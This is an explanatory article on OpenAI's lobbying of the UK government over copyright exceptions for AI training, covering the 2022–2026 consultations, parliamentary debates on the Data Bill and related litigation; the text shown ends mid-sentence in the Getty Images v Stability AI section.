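# OpenAI's UK lobbying on copyright, text and data mining, and AI legislation

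## UK copyright law and OpenAI's first evidence to Parliament, to December 2024

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has lobbied the UK on whether developers may copy protected works to train AI models without permission, and on whether the most capable models should face binding safety rules. OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) asked for a broad exception to copyright. Ministers did not grant it, and the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put off reform and promised to gather more evidence. Labour promised a law on safety rules in 2024 but had not introduced a bill by December 2026.

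### Why training raises a copyright question

Copyright gives the owner of a book, article, photograph or song the right to allow or forbid copying. Developers train a language model by running software over enormous collections of text, which they first have to gather. Text and data mining (TDM) is the usual name for copying large amounts of text, images or other data so that software can analyse it.

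According to *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, developers convert text into short sequences called tokens, and the final model contains only statistical representations of the original. The legal difficulty arises earlier, when a developer extracts material from a website and moves it to a processing platform, which may involve making at least a temporary copy. Hayleigh Bosher, who teaches intellectual property law at Brunel University London, told the committee that UK law treats storing a work electronically as reproduction, and that the exceptions for transient or incidental copies are too narrow to help developers of language models. Microsoft disagreed, arguing that developers need no licence to mine publicly available works they have accessed legally.

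Ministers agree with Bosher on the starting point. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that copying works to train a model requires a licence from the right holder (the person or company that owns the copyright) unless an exception applies. The argument is therefore largely about exceptions.

UK law has one copyright exception written for data mining, section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, which dates from 2014. It allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis, provided that the sole purpose is non-commercial research and the copy carries an acknowledgement where practicable. Contract terms that try to remove this right are unenforceable. A researcher who passes the copy to someone else or uses it for another purpose infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed. A university that subscribes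 to a set of journals can therefore mine them for non-commercial research whatever the subscription terms say about mining, but it cannot give the copies to a company without the owner's permission. The company cannot rely on section 29A to build a product either. The University of Sheffield's guidance, *Text and Data Mining (TDM)*, rules out even indirectly profit-making purposes.

All of this governs copying done in the UK. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where the copying happens decides whether it was lawful. If a developer copies a British novel in Texas and trains its model there, American law applies. In December 2024 the UK Government wrote that leading developers did not train their models in the UK and chose countries with clearer or more permissive rules, while small British firms without the means to train overseas lost out. Right holders reject the idea that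 training abroad puts a developer beyond UK law. One case testing this, Getty Images v Stability AI, was still before the High Court at that date.

UK copyright law covers only copying done in the UK, which weakens the position of both sides. A stricter law may do little for British authors if developers copy their work in the United States. A new exception would do little for models that OpenAI has already trained elsewhere, and could mainly affect where developers train next.

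### The 2022 exception and the failed code

On 28 June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Conservative ministers made the first attempt to widen the law. In the UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, they announced a plan to let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it for any purpose, including commercial ones, without further permission from the owner. Right holders could still have charged for access but not separately for mining, so a publisher selling a database subscription to an AI company would have had to include any charge for mining in the subscription price. Ministers presented the plan as a use of the UK's freedom to write its own copyright rules after leaving the EU.

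The creative industries fought the proposals. Jamie Njoku-Goodwin, who ran the music industry's trade body, said they "would have paved the way for music laundering", according to UK Music's *Cross party MPs support against copyright exception leads to key ministerial announcement* (2023). The Lords committee called the plan "misguided" and wanted ministers to pause it at once, in an earlier report quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *AI and the creative industries*.

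On 1 February 2023 George Freeman, the minister responsible for intellectual property, told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". He admitted that the government should have recognised the strength of opposition before announcing them. He also said that the plan came out after he had left the government, during political turmoil, although the UK Government press release of 28 June 2022 quotes him, as science minister, praising the new rules. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, said in the same debate that other countries had exceptions but none so wide, and that Singapore, the nearest comparison, had no creative economy on the British scale. Freeman still thought there was a real problem to solve, because researchers had told officials that they often could not work out whom to ask for permission to use material they found online.

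Other ministers still had to clear his statement before it became formal policy. The government confirmed the withdrawal that April. In a written answer of 2 May, *Copyright*, Freeman (2023) promised a code of practice by the summer instead.

The code was meant to make data-mining licences easier to get while protecting right holders. From 5 June 2023, the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), which runs copyright policy, brought together technology, creative and research representatives. Under the terms in the UK Government's *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023), firms would join voluntarily, and ministers could consider legislation if the talks broke down.

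The talks broke down. The working group last met in full on 12 October 2023, according to Out-Law, the legal news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. Copyright Agency's *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024) reports that the government confirmed the failure on 6 February 2024. Officials offered little explanation beyond calling the discussions "challenging". Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, had earlier told the Lords committee that he expected the talks to fail unless the government and the technology firms first acknowledged how copyright law applied. His explanation seems right, because a developer convinced that it needs no licence has little reason to sign a code about licences.

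### OpenAI's evidence to the House of Lords

OpenAI was one such developer. The Lords committee was holding an inquiry into large language models, and OpenAI sent it five pages of written evidence dated 5 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2024). The press covered it in January, with headlines such as *OpenAI says 'impossible' to train AI models without copyrighted materials* (Krupa, 2024).

The committee had asked OpenAI for its position on using copyrighted works in training data, and what options there were for building models without them. OpenAI replied that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" because copyright "covers virtually every sort of human expression", including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of code. It wrote that training only on books and drawings more than a century old "would not provide AI systems that meet the needs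 of today's citizens".

This is hard to dispute as a claim about copyrighted works, because nearly everything people have written recently is in copyright. But developers can train on copyrighted works with the owners' permission, and OpenAI listed licensed material as one of its three sources of training data, alongside publicly available internet material and material from its users and human trainers. To show that developers need not ask permission, OpenAI also had to argue either that nobody can license text by the trillion words or that the law does not require a licence.

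OpenAI made only the legal argument, stating in half a sentence that "copyright law does not forbid training". It cited no statute and named no country. Other developers were a little more specific. Stability AI invoked the American doctrine of fair use, and Microsoft pointed to international conventions and to exceptions in UK law. Even if Stability AI was right about fair use, that would not settle the position in Britain. Another witness, the IP Federation, made the practical argument against licensing, saying that a licensing framework was "not feasible for large scale AI". The Copyright Licensing Agency answered that collective licences, under which one body licenses the works of many owners, already gave developers a practical route.

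At this stage OpenAI did not ask for a new exception. It offered right holders opt-outs of its own design. Website owners could block GPTBot, the program that collects web pages for the company, and artists could ask OpenAI to leave their images out of future training sets for its image generator, DALL·E. OpenAI had also signed a deal with the Associated Press and was negotiating others. It said the purpose of such deals was to reach material that was otherwise inaccessible and to display content in ways that copyright law would not otherwise allow, which is different from paying for training on the open web.

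In a short passage on safety rules in the same submission, OpenAI supported the UK's new AI Safety Institute, testing by independent experts, and more research on measuring dangerous capabilities, which would help policymakers decide "which systems should be subject to heightened safety obligations". It neither asked for nor opposed a UK statute.

The House of Lords committee quoted OpenAI's "impossible" claim in its report of 2 February 2024, but concluded that it was unfair for technology firms to profit from right holders' material "without permission or compensation". It wrote that the government could not "sit on its hands for the next decade" while the courts built up case law, which a witness from Meta had estimated would take ten years or more. The committee wanted ministers to publish their view of whether the law protected right holders well enough, and to prepare legislation if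 the dispute over the code was still unresolved by spring 2024. It also wanted right holders to have a way of checking training data.

However, the committee did not insist that developers ask permission first. Getty Images had told it that opt-outs contradict the basic principle of copyright, and Publishers' Licensing Services had warned that models cannot easily unlearn material they have been trained on. The committee still accepted that a code might work "on an opt-in or opt-out basis", provided creators could fully exercise their rights. OpenAI had lost the argument about fairness, but some form of opt-out regime remained possible.

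The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), replied for the government on 17 April. She restated the basic rule about licences and exceptions, acknowledged that its application to AI was disputed, and declined to comment on cases before the courts. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" in a letter reported in UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. Two months later Labour won the general election and took over that work.

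### The consultation of December 2024

The new government opened a consultation on 17 December 2024 that ran until 25 February 2025. It aimed to give right holders control over the use of their works and the ability to seek payment for it, to give developers easy and lawful access to large volumes of material, and to increase transparency about what goes into a model and what comes out. Ministers thought the courts would take too long to settle the law and might never settle it, and they set out four options.

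Option 0 was to do nothing, which ministers disliked because it would prolong the uncertainty. Option 1 would require an express licence in every case, and firms offering services in the UK could not avoid the requirement by training abroad. Ministers feared this would drive developers away and keep some of the most capable models out of the British market.

Option 2 was a broad exception that would allow data mining for any purpose, without permission and with few or no restrictions, much like the 2022 plan. The government judged that right holders would lose control and payment, and that the change might be hard to reconcile with international treaties.

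Option 3 was a copyright exception with an opt-out. Developers could mine any work to which they had lawful access unless the right holder had reserved their rights by stating, ideally in machine-readable form, that the work could not be mined. Developers would also have to be open about their training material. The option was modelled on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. The government preferred it, and promised not to introduce the exception without effective measures on rights reservation and transparency.

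Suppose a London start-up wants to train a commercial model on computers in the UK, using a recent novel and a free-to-read news site.

| Option | The novel | The news site |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no change | The start-up needs a licence from the author or publisher, whoever holds the rights, unless it can show that an existing exception applies. Section 29A does not help, because the purpose is commercial. | The same rule applies. Free to read does not mean free to copy, so the start-up must ask the news publisher. |
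| 1: licensing in all cases | It may train only with an express licence, at whatever price the right holder will accept. | It may train only with an express licence from the news publisher. |
| 2: broad exception | It may train without asking, and pays at most for a copy of the book. | It may train without asking or paying. |
| 3: exception with opt-out | It may train if it has lawful access, for example through a bought e-book, and if no right holder has reserved the rights. Otherwise it needs a licence. | It may train without asking or paying unless the publisher has reserved its rights. If so, it needs a licence. |

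The answers under Option 3 are the hardest to predict. More than half of news publishers were already blocking the main AI crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site crawlers should not visit. If that counted in law as a valid reservation of rights, the start-up would more likely than not have to negotiate with the news site.

Rights are harder to reserve for a novel than for a website, because robots.txt works for websites and not for individual books. A publisher might put a reservation in its e-book file while an unmarked copy remained on someone else's server. The government thought a reservation should perhaps apply to every copy of a work, but it had not decided, and it asked respondents what a developer should do. OpenAI submitted its response on the closing day and chose Option 2.

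## OpenAI's case for a broad exception, February to April 2025

OpenAI answered the consultation through an online survey and published its answers five weeks later. It had already turned down a chance to explain its views in public, at a joint hearing on AI and copyright that two House of Commons committees held on 4 February 2025. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said that OpenAI and Google had told MPs they could not take part while the consultation was open, and that MPs had chosen not to press them (House of Commons, *Oral evidence*, 2025). The Startup Coalition, a lobby group with about 4,000 start-ups in its network, did send a representative, Vinous Ali, to argue for Option 2.

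Onwurah wrote to both companies on 12 March. She asked four questions, gave them three weeks to reply and asked them to send someone to any future public session, Screen Daily reported. Option 3 depended on technical tools that had yet to be developed, and she wanted to know whether the companies thought they could deliver them, according to *SITC Chair writes to Google, OpenAI on AI, copyright* (Mann, 2025). Both replied on 2 April. Google enclosed its submission and offered to attend later hearings (Google, 2025). OpenAI published its submission that day with a short summary, and warned in *Our response to the UK's copyright consultation* (2025) that the alternative to its proposals was to "cede AI leadership".

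### Option 2 with three conditions

The government had described Option 2 as an exception with few or no restrictions. OpenAI proposed three restrictions: developers should use lawfully obtained copies, should not distribute those copies or use them for anything else, and should take reasonable measures to prevent infringing outputs.

It borrowed the first two conditions from foreign law, and much of its argument rested on comparing the UK with four other jurisdictions.

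| Jurisdiction | May a company train a commercial model without permission? | Can right holders opt out? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, on works it can lawfully access, under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes, if it has lawful access and uses the copies for no other purpose, under section 244 of the Copyright Act | No general opt-out |
| Japan | Yes, under a 2019 exception for uses that do not involve enjoying the thoughts or sentiments in a work | No general opt-out |
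| US | Only if the use counts as fair use, which courts decide case by case | No general opt-out |

Under the condition about lawful copies, a developer could not download novels from a pirate site. It would have to buy them or subscribe to a service that holds them, and OpenAI pointed out that right holders would then receive compensation. But they would be paid only for access. If an e-book costs £8, the author might earn a royalty on one sale to a company that trains several models with it. A free news site would earn nothing, because a developer can lawfully open its pages without paying. The publisher could put up a paywall, but it would have no legal right to refuse training itself. OpenAI did not say whether a crawler that ignores a robots.txt file still has lawful access, which would matter a great deal to publishers who want to keep their sites free to read.

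The ban on other uses would stop a developer from selling its training library or turning it into a reading service. The condition on outputs would require developers to try to prevent infringing outputs, but not to guarantee that none occur. OpenAI listed several methods: removing duplicate works from the training data, which makes a model less likely to memorise them; teaching the model to refuse requests to recite protected text; and using separate software to block infringing material as the model produces it. It opposed strict filters because a model may lawfully quote a sentence from a book to explain a writing technique.

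OpenAI wanted ministers to regulate what models produce and leave training alone. It argued that an infringing output harms an identifiable owner, while limits on training would hold back every use of the technology. By contrast, The New York Times, which sued OpenAI in December 2023, argues that OpenAI copied its journalism at scale to build commercial substitutes for it, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). If that is right, a chatbot can take a newspaper's readers without reproducing an article, and a rule about infringing outputs would not help the newspaper.

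### The case against Option 3

OpenAI objected to Option 3 mainly because it thought too many right holders would opt out. If they could reserve their rights easily and collectively, it argued, most copyrighted data might become unavailable. Only firms that already had plenty of data or money could then train advanced models. Everyone else would be in roughly the same position as under Option 0, but would also have to comply with transparency rules. Uses that do not compete with authors, such as translation, spam detection and medical research, would suffer too.

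The forecast is plausible, at least for news. Google (2025) cited research from the Reuters Institute at Oxford that found half of news sites already blocked OpenAI's crawler and nearly a quarter blocked Google's. But a publisher could use the same forecast to argue against an exception without an opt-out. If most owners would refuse once refusing became easy, such an exception would override what they want.

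OpenAI also argued that no machine-readable standard worked at scale, especially for individual works. With robots.txt, a publisher must either name each crawler or set one rule for all unknown crawlers, whatever their purpose. OpenAI added that the file applies to whole websites and cannot distinguish between items on them. Google contradicted this, pointing out that publishers can use robots.txt to block individual web addresses, including that of a single image. This helps only copyright owners who control the website, since a photographer, for example, cannot edit the robots.txt file of a magazine that has published her picture.

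The alternative is to put a label inside the file, but labels disappear when people repost or convert files, and existing copies do not carry them. At the February hearing, Sebastian Posth, who runs the rights-management company Liccium, had described a way to avoid both problems. He helped start the International Standard Content Code, an algorithm that computes a short identifier from a file's content. The owner publishes the identifier with a statement of what developers may do with the work, and can update the statement at any time. A developer runs the algorithm on its own copy, gets the same or a similar identifier, and looks up the statement.

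The code became an international standard only in May 2024, and Ali objected that start-ups would have to keep checking for new opt-outs. OpenAI described the position in early 2025 fairly, but part of the problem was that few people had adopted the available tools, and legislation could change that.

OpenAI also complained about cost. Developers adjust their models often, and OpenAI wrote that each training run would need a new legal review to check whether owners had reserved more of the data. It described a cycle of "verification, removal, and retraining". Elsewhere in the submission, however, it argued that reservations should apply only to future training, because there is not yet a way to remove what a model has already learned. Under that rule, a developer would remove newly reserved works before its next training run and leave existing models unchanged, which would avoid much of the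 retraining.

OpenAI used the EU as its example of what goes wrong, writing that European right holders were reserving their rights in many different ways, that developers could not tell which reservations were valid, and that officials were still drafting the transparency rules. Not everyone outside the creative industries agreed. Keller (2025), responding for the Open Future Foundation, a civil-society group, supported Option 3 and called the European approach "a sensible balance" in *Response Submitted to Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*.

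### The narrower answers

OpenAI took some of its firmest positions later in the survey, where they attracted less notice. When asked whether the government should encourage collective licensing, it said no, arguing that mandatory licences would turn the system into an opt-in, although the question was only about encouraging licensing.

On input transparency, OpenAI wanted developers to describe their data sources in general narrative terms, building on the documents they already publish about their models. It opposed listing individual works or web addresses, which it said would expose trade secrets and could affect national security. It argued that the UK should not go beyond EU requirements, and that developers were "likely to deprioritize the market" if the UK demanded more sensitive information than other countries. OpenAI was also lobbying the EU's AI Office to accept ranges or rounded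 numbers for the size of training datasets.

An author could not learn from a narrative description whether a developer had used her book. OpenAI openly linked transparency to payment, writing that greater transparency would intensify right holders' demands for mass licensing. Its warning that developers might delay or withhold products from the British market is harder to judge. It did not say which products, and it described the UK as one of the world's leading adopters of AI. If so, developers would lose revenue by neglecting it.

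OpenAI opposed any attempt to apply UK copyright rules to training abroad. It asked whether a developer in Japan, training on a work with one owner there and another in the UK, should pay the Japanese owner for copying that Japanese law allows, or the British owner for rights that do not apply in Japan. The legal point is sound as far as the copying goes. Accepting it would also mean that no British reform could cover the leading developers' existing models.

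If ministers did choose Option 3, OpenAI wanted lenient enforcement. It said developers that overlooked a reservation should get a reasonable opportunity to correct the mistake, and should face legal measures only if they kept ignoring the reservation in future training. It justified the limit to future training partly by saying that models "do not store works". The Munich Regional Court has since rejected that description in a case brought against OpenAI by the music-rights society GEMA. It found that the company's models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).

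OpenAI wanted liability to fall on users who deliberately bypass a model's safeguards to produce infringing material, not on developers that had tried in good faith to prevent it. It also asked for an assurance that existing copyright exceptions would cover running a finished model, and warned that developers might otherwise leave the UK. American courts are now considering a related question. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file a brief arguing that OpenAI's training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

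OpenAI supported one new restriction, a separate law against unauthorised digital replicas of an artist's voice or likeness. It had backed a similar American bill, the NO FAKES Act. Such a law would give performers protection that copyright does not, while letting developers keep training as before.

### Google's submission and the right holders' position

Google agreed that Option 2 would make the UK most competitive but did not ask for it. It preferred an amended Option 3, which would let developers mine works for any purpose unless the owner had opted out, and would add a new exception for commercial research. Google thought the technology for opting out already existed. Since September 2023, publishers had been able to use Google-Extended, a robots.txt control, to keep their sites out of training for its Gemini models without affecting their place in Google Search.

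This concession was smaller than it looks. Google wrote that training on the open web "must be free" and that opting out would give owners the right to refuse but no right to payment. It did not define commercial research or say whether owners could also opt out of the exception for it. If they could not, and if developing a model counted as research, Google's proposal would come close to Option 2. Like OpenAI, Google opposed detailed disclosure and wanted users to be liable when they deliberately produced infringing material. It added that developers cannot identify the copyright status of everything they collect, because owners do not have to register copyright.

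The two companies' interests may explain the difference. Publishers blocked OpenAI's crawler about twice as often as Google's, so OpenAI would lose access to more material than Google under an opt-out. Google also owns YouTube and is one of the data-rich firms that OpenAI expected to do well under Option 3.

Right holders wanted neither scheme. Posth, whose business depends on opt-outs, told MPs that creators preferred to give permission first or to license their work. Woollacott reports in *OpenAI woos UK government amid consultation on AI training and copyright* that the Society of Authors called the government's proposals "the biggest wholesale attack on British books in history". On this view, developers should have had to ask owners for permission, while Google and OpenAI were disagreeing about how owners could refuse it.

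### The economic evidence

OpenAI argued that investment goes where copyright law clearly allows training. It wrote that fair use had made its American investments possible, including Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure. British ministers already believed that copyright influenced where developers trained their models. But OpenAI also named planning rules and energy costs as reasons to choose one country over another, and it offered no evidence of how much copyright matters compared with them.

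OpenAI's own decisions do not fit the argument well. It chose the UK for its first international office in 2023, partly for the local researchers and engineers, in the same year that ministers abandoned the last plan for a broad exception. Copyright may still affect where OpenAI trains its models, because that office has a small research staff and is not a data centre. But OpenAI announced Stargate while the New York Times was suing it over training and before any court had decided whether that training was fair use, so it evidently does not need legal certainty before it commits very large sums.

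To reassure artists, OpenAI argued that well-designed exceptions do not cause economic losses in the creative industries. For the US, it cited a report by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body that later filed a brief supporting OpenAI in New York. For Japan, it cited figures showing that music and animation had kept growing after the 2019 exception. Ali gave much the same answer at the hearing when Natasha Irons MP asked how British creators would protect their incomes.

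These figures show that the industries grew, but they do not isolate the effect of an exception. Japanese animation might have grown because of demand from abroad, and it might have grown faster if studios could have charged developers. The animation report dates from 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so the report offers very little evidence about competition from generative AI. Evidence of no losses would not have satisfied ministers either. Chris Bryant, the culture minister, told MPs in April 2025 that any change would have to bring "more control and more remuneration for the creative industries", Woollacott reported.

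On competition, OpenAI called itself a medium-sized challenger and argued that compulsory licensing would entrench the largest technology companies, which can afford to buy data and already own games and television studios whose material they would not license to rivals. James Smith, whose start-up Human Native AI runs a marketplace for training data, gave this argument some support. He told MPs that a developer who wants British news has to negotiate a separate contract and build a separate technical connection with each publisher, which is a serious burden for a small firm.

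The problem is less serious for OpenAI. More than 20 publications, including those of News Corp, Condé Nast and Hearst, had become its partners by the end of 2024, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. OpenAI does not regard these deals as payment for training on the open web, but they show that it can negotiate with large rights holders when it wants to.

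Smith's solution was a marketplace where one connection would give access to many publishers. Collective licences would also save small developers much negotiation, yet OpenAI did not want the government to encourage them. It left 17 of the survey's questions blank, including one on whether copyright rules should take account of an AI firm's size, where it could have proposed relief for start-ups. It also left blank a question about how much it paid for licences each year. Without that figure it is hard to tell how heavy a burden licensing would be.

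### Legal certainty in the United States

OpenAI presented American law as the clear alternative to Europe's. Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the culture committee, had already questioned its clarity at the February hearing, saying the many lawsuits showed that fair use was not settled. On 11 February 2025, two weeks before OpenAI filed its submission, a federal court in Delaware rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had built a legal search tool with material derived from summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

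Two California judges then found in June 2025 that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books to train their models. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) described fair-use doctrine as "not marching in a single direction". On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the decision against Ross. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, Madigan (2026) still thinks their reasoning threatens companies like OpenAI (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*).

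OpenAI's own case is before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of news organisations each asked him on 4 September 2026 to decide central questions without a trial. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles that OpenAI and Microsoft had taken. OpenAI relies on the two California rulings. The New York Times replies that the authors in those cases had not shown that AI outputs competed with their books.

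The US government supports OpenAI. In a statement dated 1 September 2026, which appears in The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), the Justice Department argued that training on copyrighted text does not in itself violate copyright law. It repeated an argument OpenAI had made in London, that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, but took no position on whether licensing was feasible. It also noted that President Trump had encouraged Congress to consider enabling collective rights systems, the kind of arrangement OpenAI had told British ministers not to encourage.

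Ali was right when she told Dinenage that the American administration was unlikely to become much more restrictive. But the administration's statement does not bind Judge Stein, who had not ruled as of 2 November 2026. Any trial would probably begin in 2027.

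## The Data Bill and the government's retreat on copyright, 2025 to 2026

In May and June 2025, while ministers were still working through the consultation responses, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill so that AI developers would have to tell copyright owners which works they had used. The bill was mainly about how organisations collect and share data.

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench (non-party) peer, led the attempt. The bill suited her purpose because it would let ministers regulate the data that businesses hold and fine those that broke the rules. One version of her amendment treated a developer's training material as another kind of business data.

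Ministers also needed the bill soon, which gave them more reason to compromise. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, told the House on 19 May that it had to become law quickly "for EU data adequacy reasons", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill Debate* (2025). He meant the EU's recognition that British data protection is good enough for personal data to flow freely between the EU and the UK.

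Kidron had tabled her first amendments in late 2024. Peers adopted them, but the government removed them in a Commons committee in March 2025, and the Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins failed to restore them, as Decision Marketing's *Peers stand firm as data reforms ‘ping pong’ continues* reports. The bill then went back to the Lords.

### What developers would have had to disclose

On 12 May peers voted by 272 to 125 for amendment 49B to the *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2025). The amendment would have obliged ministers to make developers publish information about the material they used at every stage, including retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers a question. Developers would also have had to give copyright owners an effective way to identify each of their works that had gone into a model.

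The amendment would also have required developers to name each crawler they used, the company responsible for it and its purposes, even if another firm ran it on their behalf. A news publisher that had blocked GPTBot could then have found out whether OpenAI was using other crawlers.

The duty would have applied to any business that offered an AI model and either had a significant number of UK users or targeted the UK market, wherever it had trained the model. UK copyright law does not cover copying done abroad, but Parliament can attach conditions to offering a service in the UK. The duty would very likely have covered ChatGPT.

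OpenAI had opposed mandatory disclosure of this kind in its response to the consultation, about eleven weeks before the vote on 49B. The response does not show whether the company lobbied ministers or peers against Kidron's amendments.

Kidron's next two versions asked less of the government.

| Amendment | Vote in the Lords | What owners would have learned | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49B | 12 May: 272 to 125 | Every work of theirs that a developer had used, and which crawlers it relied on | Draft regulations within 12 months of the Act |
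| 49D | 19 May: 289 to 118 | Which of their works a developer had used and how it had obtained them | Draft regulations within six months of a government report on AI and copyright |
| 49F | 2 June: 242 to 116 | Which of their works a developer had used, how it had obtained them and who had supplied the data | A draft bill within three months of the government's report |

Amendment 49F would have required ministers to produce a draft bill for parliamentary committees to examine, which would not have imposed a duty on any developer. According to the UK Parliament record, ministers would also have had to tell MPs how much infringement they thought was taking place, in the UK and overseas, and what it cost the economy.

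Conservatives cast 156 of the 272 votes for 49B, three years after a Conservative government had proposed letting developers mine anything they could lawfully access. Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the committee that took OpenAI's evidence in 2023, voted with Kidron in all three divisions. Only 7 Labour peers rebelled on 12 May, 18 on 19 May and 7 on 2 June. Lord Knight was one of the 18, although he thought the bill as written did creators no active harm. He said the creative sector's trust in the government had collapsed because the consultation "preferred the wrong option".

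### Why ministers refused

Ministers wanted to wait for the consultation results rather than legislate in a "piecemeal" fashion, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*. This is a reasonable objection to changing the rules on what developers may copy, because those rules depended on the choice between the four options. It is a weaker objection to disclosure, because Kidron's amendments did not change the rules on copying. Copyright owners could have used the disclosed information to demand licences under Option 0 or Option 1, and to check whether developers were respecting opt-outs under Option 3.

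Decision Marketing reports that ministers removed 49B by invoking financial privilege, the right of the Commons to refuse Lords amendments that involve public money. Beyond the Vote (2025) records that MPs rejected 49D on 22 May by 195 votes to 124. In the debate published in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), the minister told peers that by 2 June copyright was the only issue left in the bill.

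The Commons then rejected amendment 49F because it considered the proposed statement to MPs "unnecessary", according to Parallel Parliament. On 4 June, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch offered substitute amendments for the government. Kidron asked peers to insist on her own, arguing that standing in the way of creators who want to identify who is taking their work "is not neutral; it is aiding and abetting", as quoted by Parallel Parliament. The bill became law on 19 June 2025 without the disclosure duty.

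### Two documents instead of a duty

Section 135 of the Act required ministers to assess the economic impact of the options in the consultation, and section 136 required them to report on how developers use copyright works. According to DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026), the report had to cover technical tools, developers' access to data, disclosure, licensing, and enforcement, including enforcement by a regulator. Ministers had to consider AI systems developed overseas as well as in the UK. Section 137 also required a progress statement, which ministers published on 15 December 2025.

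Ministers also held three round tables with creative, media and AI companies and academics, and brought together 50 experts in technical working groups. The Act gave ministers nine months to produce the two main documents (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). They published both on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed.

The consultation had drawn 11,520 responses, 10,110 through the online survey and 1,410 by email. According to the law firm DLA Piper, 88% of survey respondents chose Option 1, licensing in all cases, 7% preferred no change, and only 3% chose Option 3, the government's own proposal. The firm puts support for Option 2, which OpenAI had chosen, at 5%, but its percentages add up to more than 100, and the other three figures leave only about 2% for Option 2.

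According to the UK Government report, most responses to the consultation reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters that campaigners had circulated. The responses therefore can't be read as a poll of public opinion. Technology companies mostly favoured Option 2 or Option 3. Even so, very few respondents supported Option 3, which the government had proposed as a compromise.

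### The March 2026 report

Ministers wrote that an exception with an opt-out (Option 3) was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", and they named no replacement. Creative businesses had told them that opting out would be impractical. Some AI developers and researchers had complained that Option 3 was more restrictive than the law in other countries, and OpenAI had made the same complaint.

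The government did not adopt Option 2 in its place. Ministers said they would reform copyright only when they were confident that a change would reward right holders fairly and give developers access to high-quality content. Until then they would gather evidence and consider other approaches. Fairhurst (2026) wrote in *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* that the government had "essentially binned all of its options". That is a fair description, but in practice the policy leaves Option 0, the existing law, in force.

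The report also addressed OpenAI's main economic argument. Ministers still thought that copyright law affects where developers train, but they were uncertain whether reform would bring significant investment to the UK and how much the economy would gain from it. The impact assessment did not resolve these uncertainties. The government presented it as an illustration of the likely costs and benefits and a guide to what evidence to collect next.

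Ministers decided to wait on most of the narrower questions. They would not intervene in the licensing market for now. They would work with industry on best practice for input transparency, which might later inform legislation, and would monitor how courts and governments elsewhere treated models developed outside the UK. They did propose to remove the special copyright protection for works that a computer generates without a human author. They also promised to explore new protection against digital replicas, which OpenAI had supported.

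The delay mattered most for disclosure. If the Commons had accepted amendment 49D, the publication of a report in March 2026 would have required ministers to lay draft regulations before Parliament by September. On 27 August, the government was still considering what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide.

The government said so in reply to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a law requiring developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. More than 10,000 people had signed it, enough to require a response. The government pointed to a review, announced in March, of how creators can control the use of their work online. The review covers technical standards and best practice on transparency, and will inform a decision on whether the government should act. The government did not rule out Phelan's proposal,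 but it set no date for a decision.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Ministers had given developments in litigation as one reason to wait, but the main British case no longer concerned the question that mattered most to them. Getty Images, which owns one of the world's largest image libraries, sued the developer Stability AI in 2023, alleging that it had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's pictures without permission.

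By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and it abandoned its training claim, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. It also dropped its claim about the images the model produced. The High Court therefore never decided whether a developer may train on copyrighted works in Britain without a licence.

Getty kept a claim for secondary infringement. UK law forbids a company from importing or dealing in an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. For example, a bookseller who knowingly imports pirated paperbacks can be liable even though someone else printed them abroad. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because producing the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) would have infringed copyright if Stability had done it in the UK (Adde 2026,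 *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

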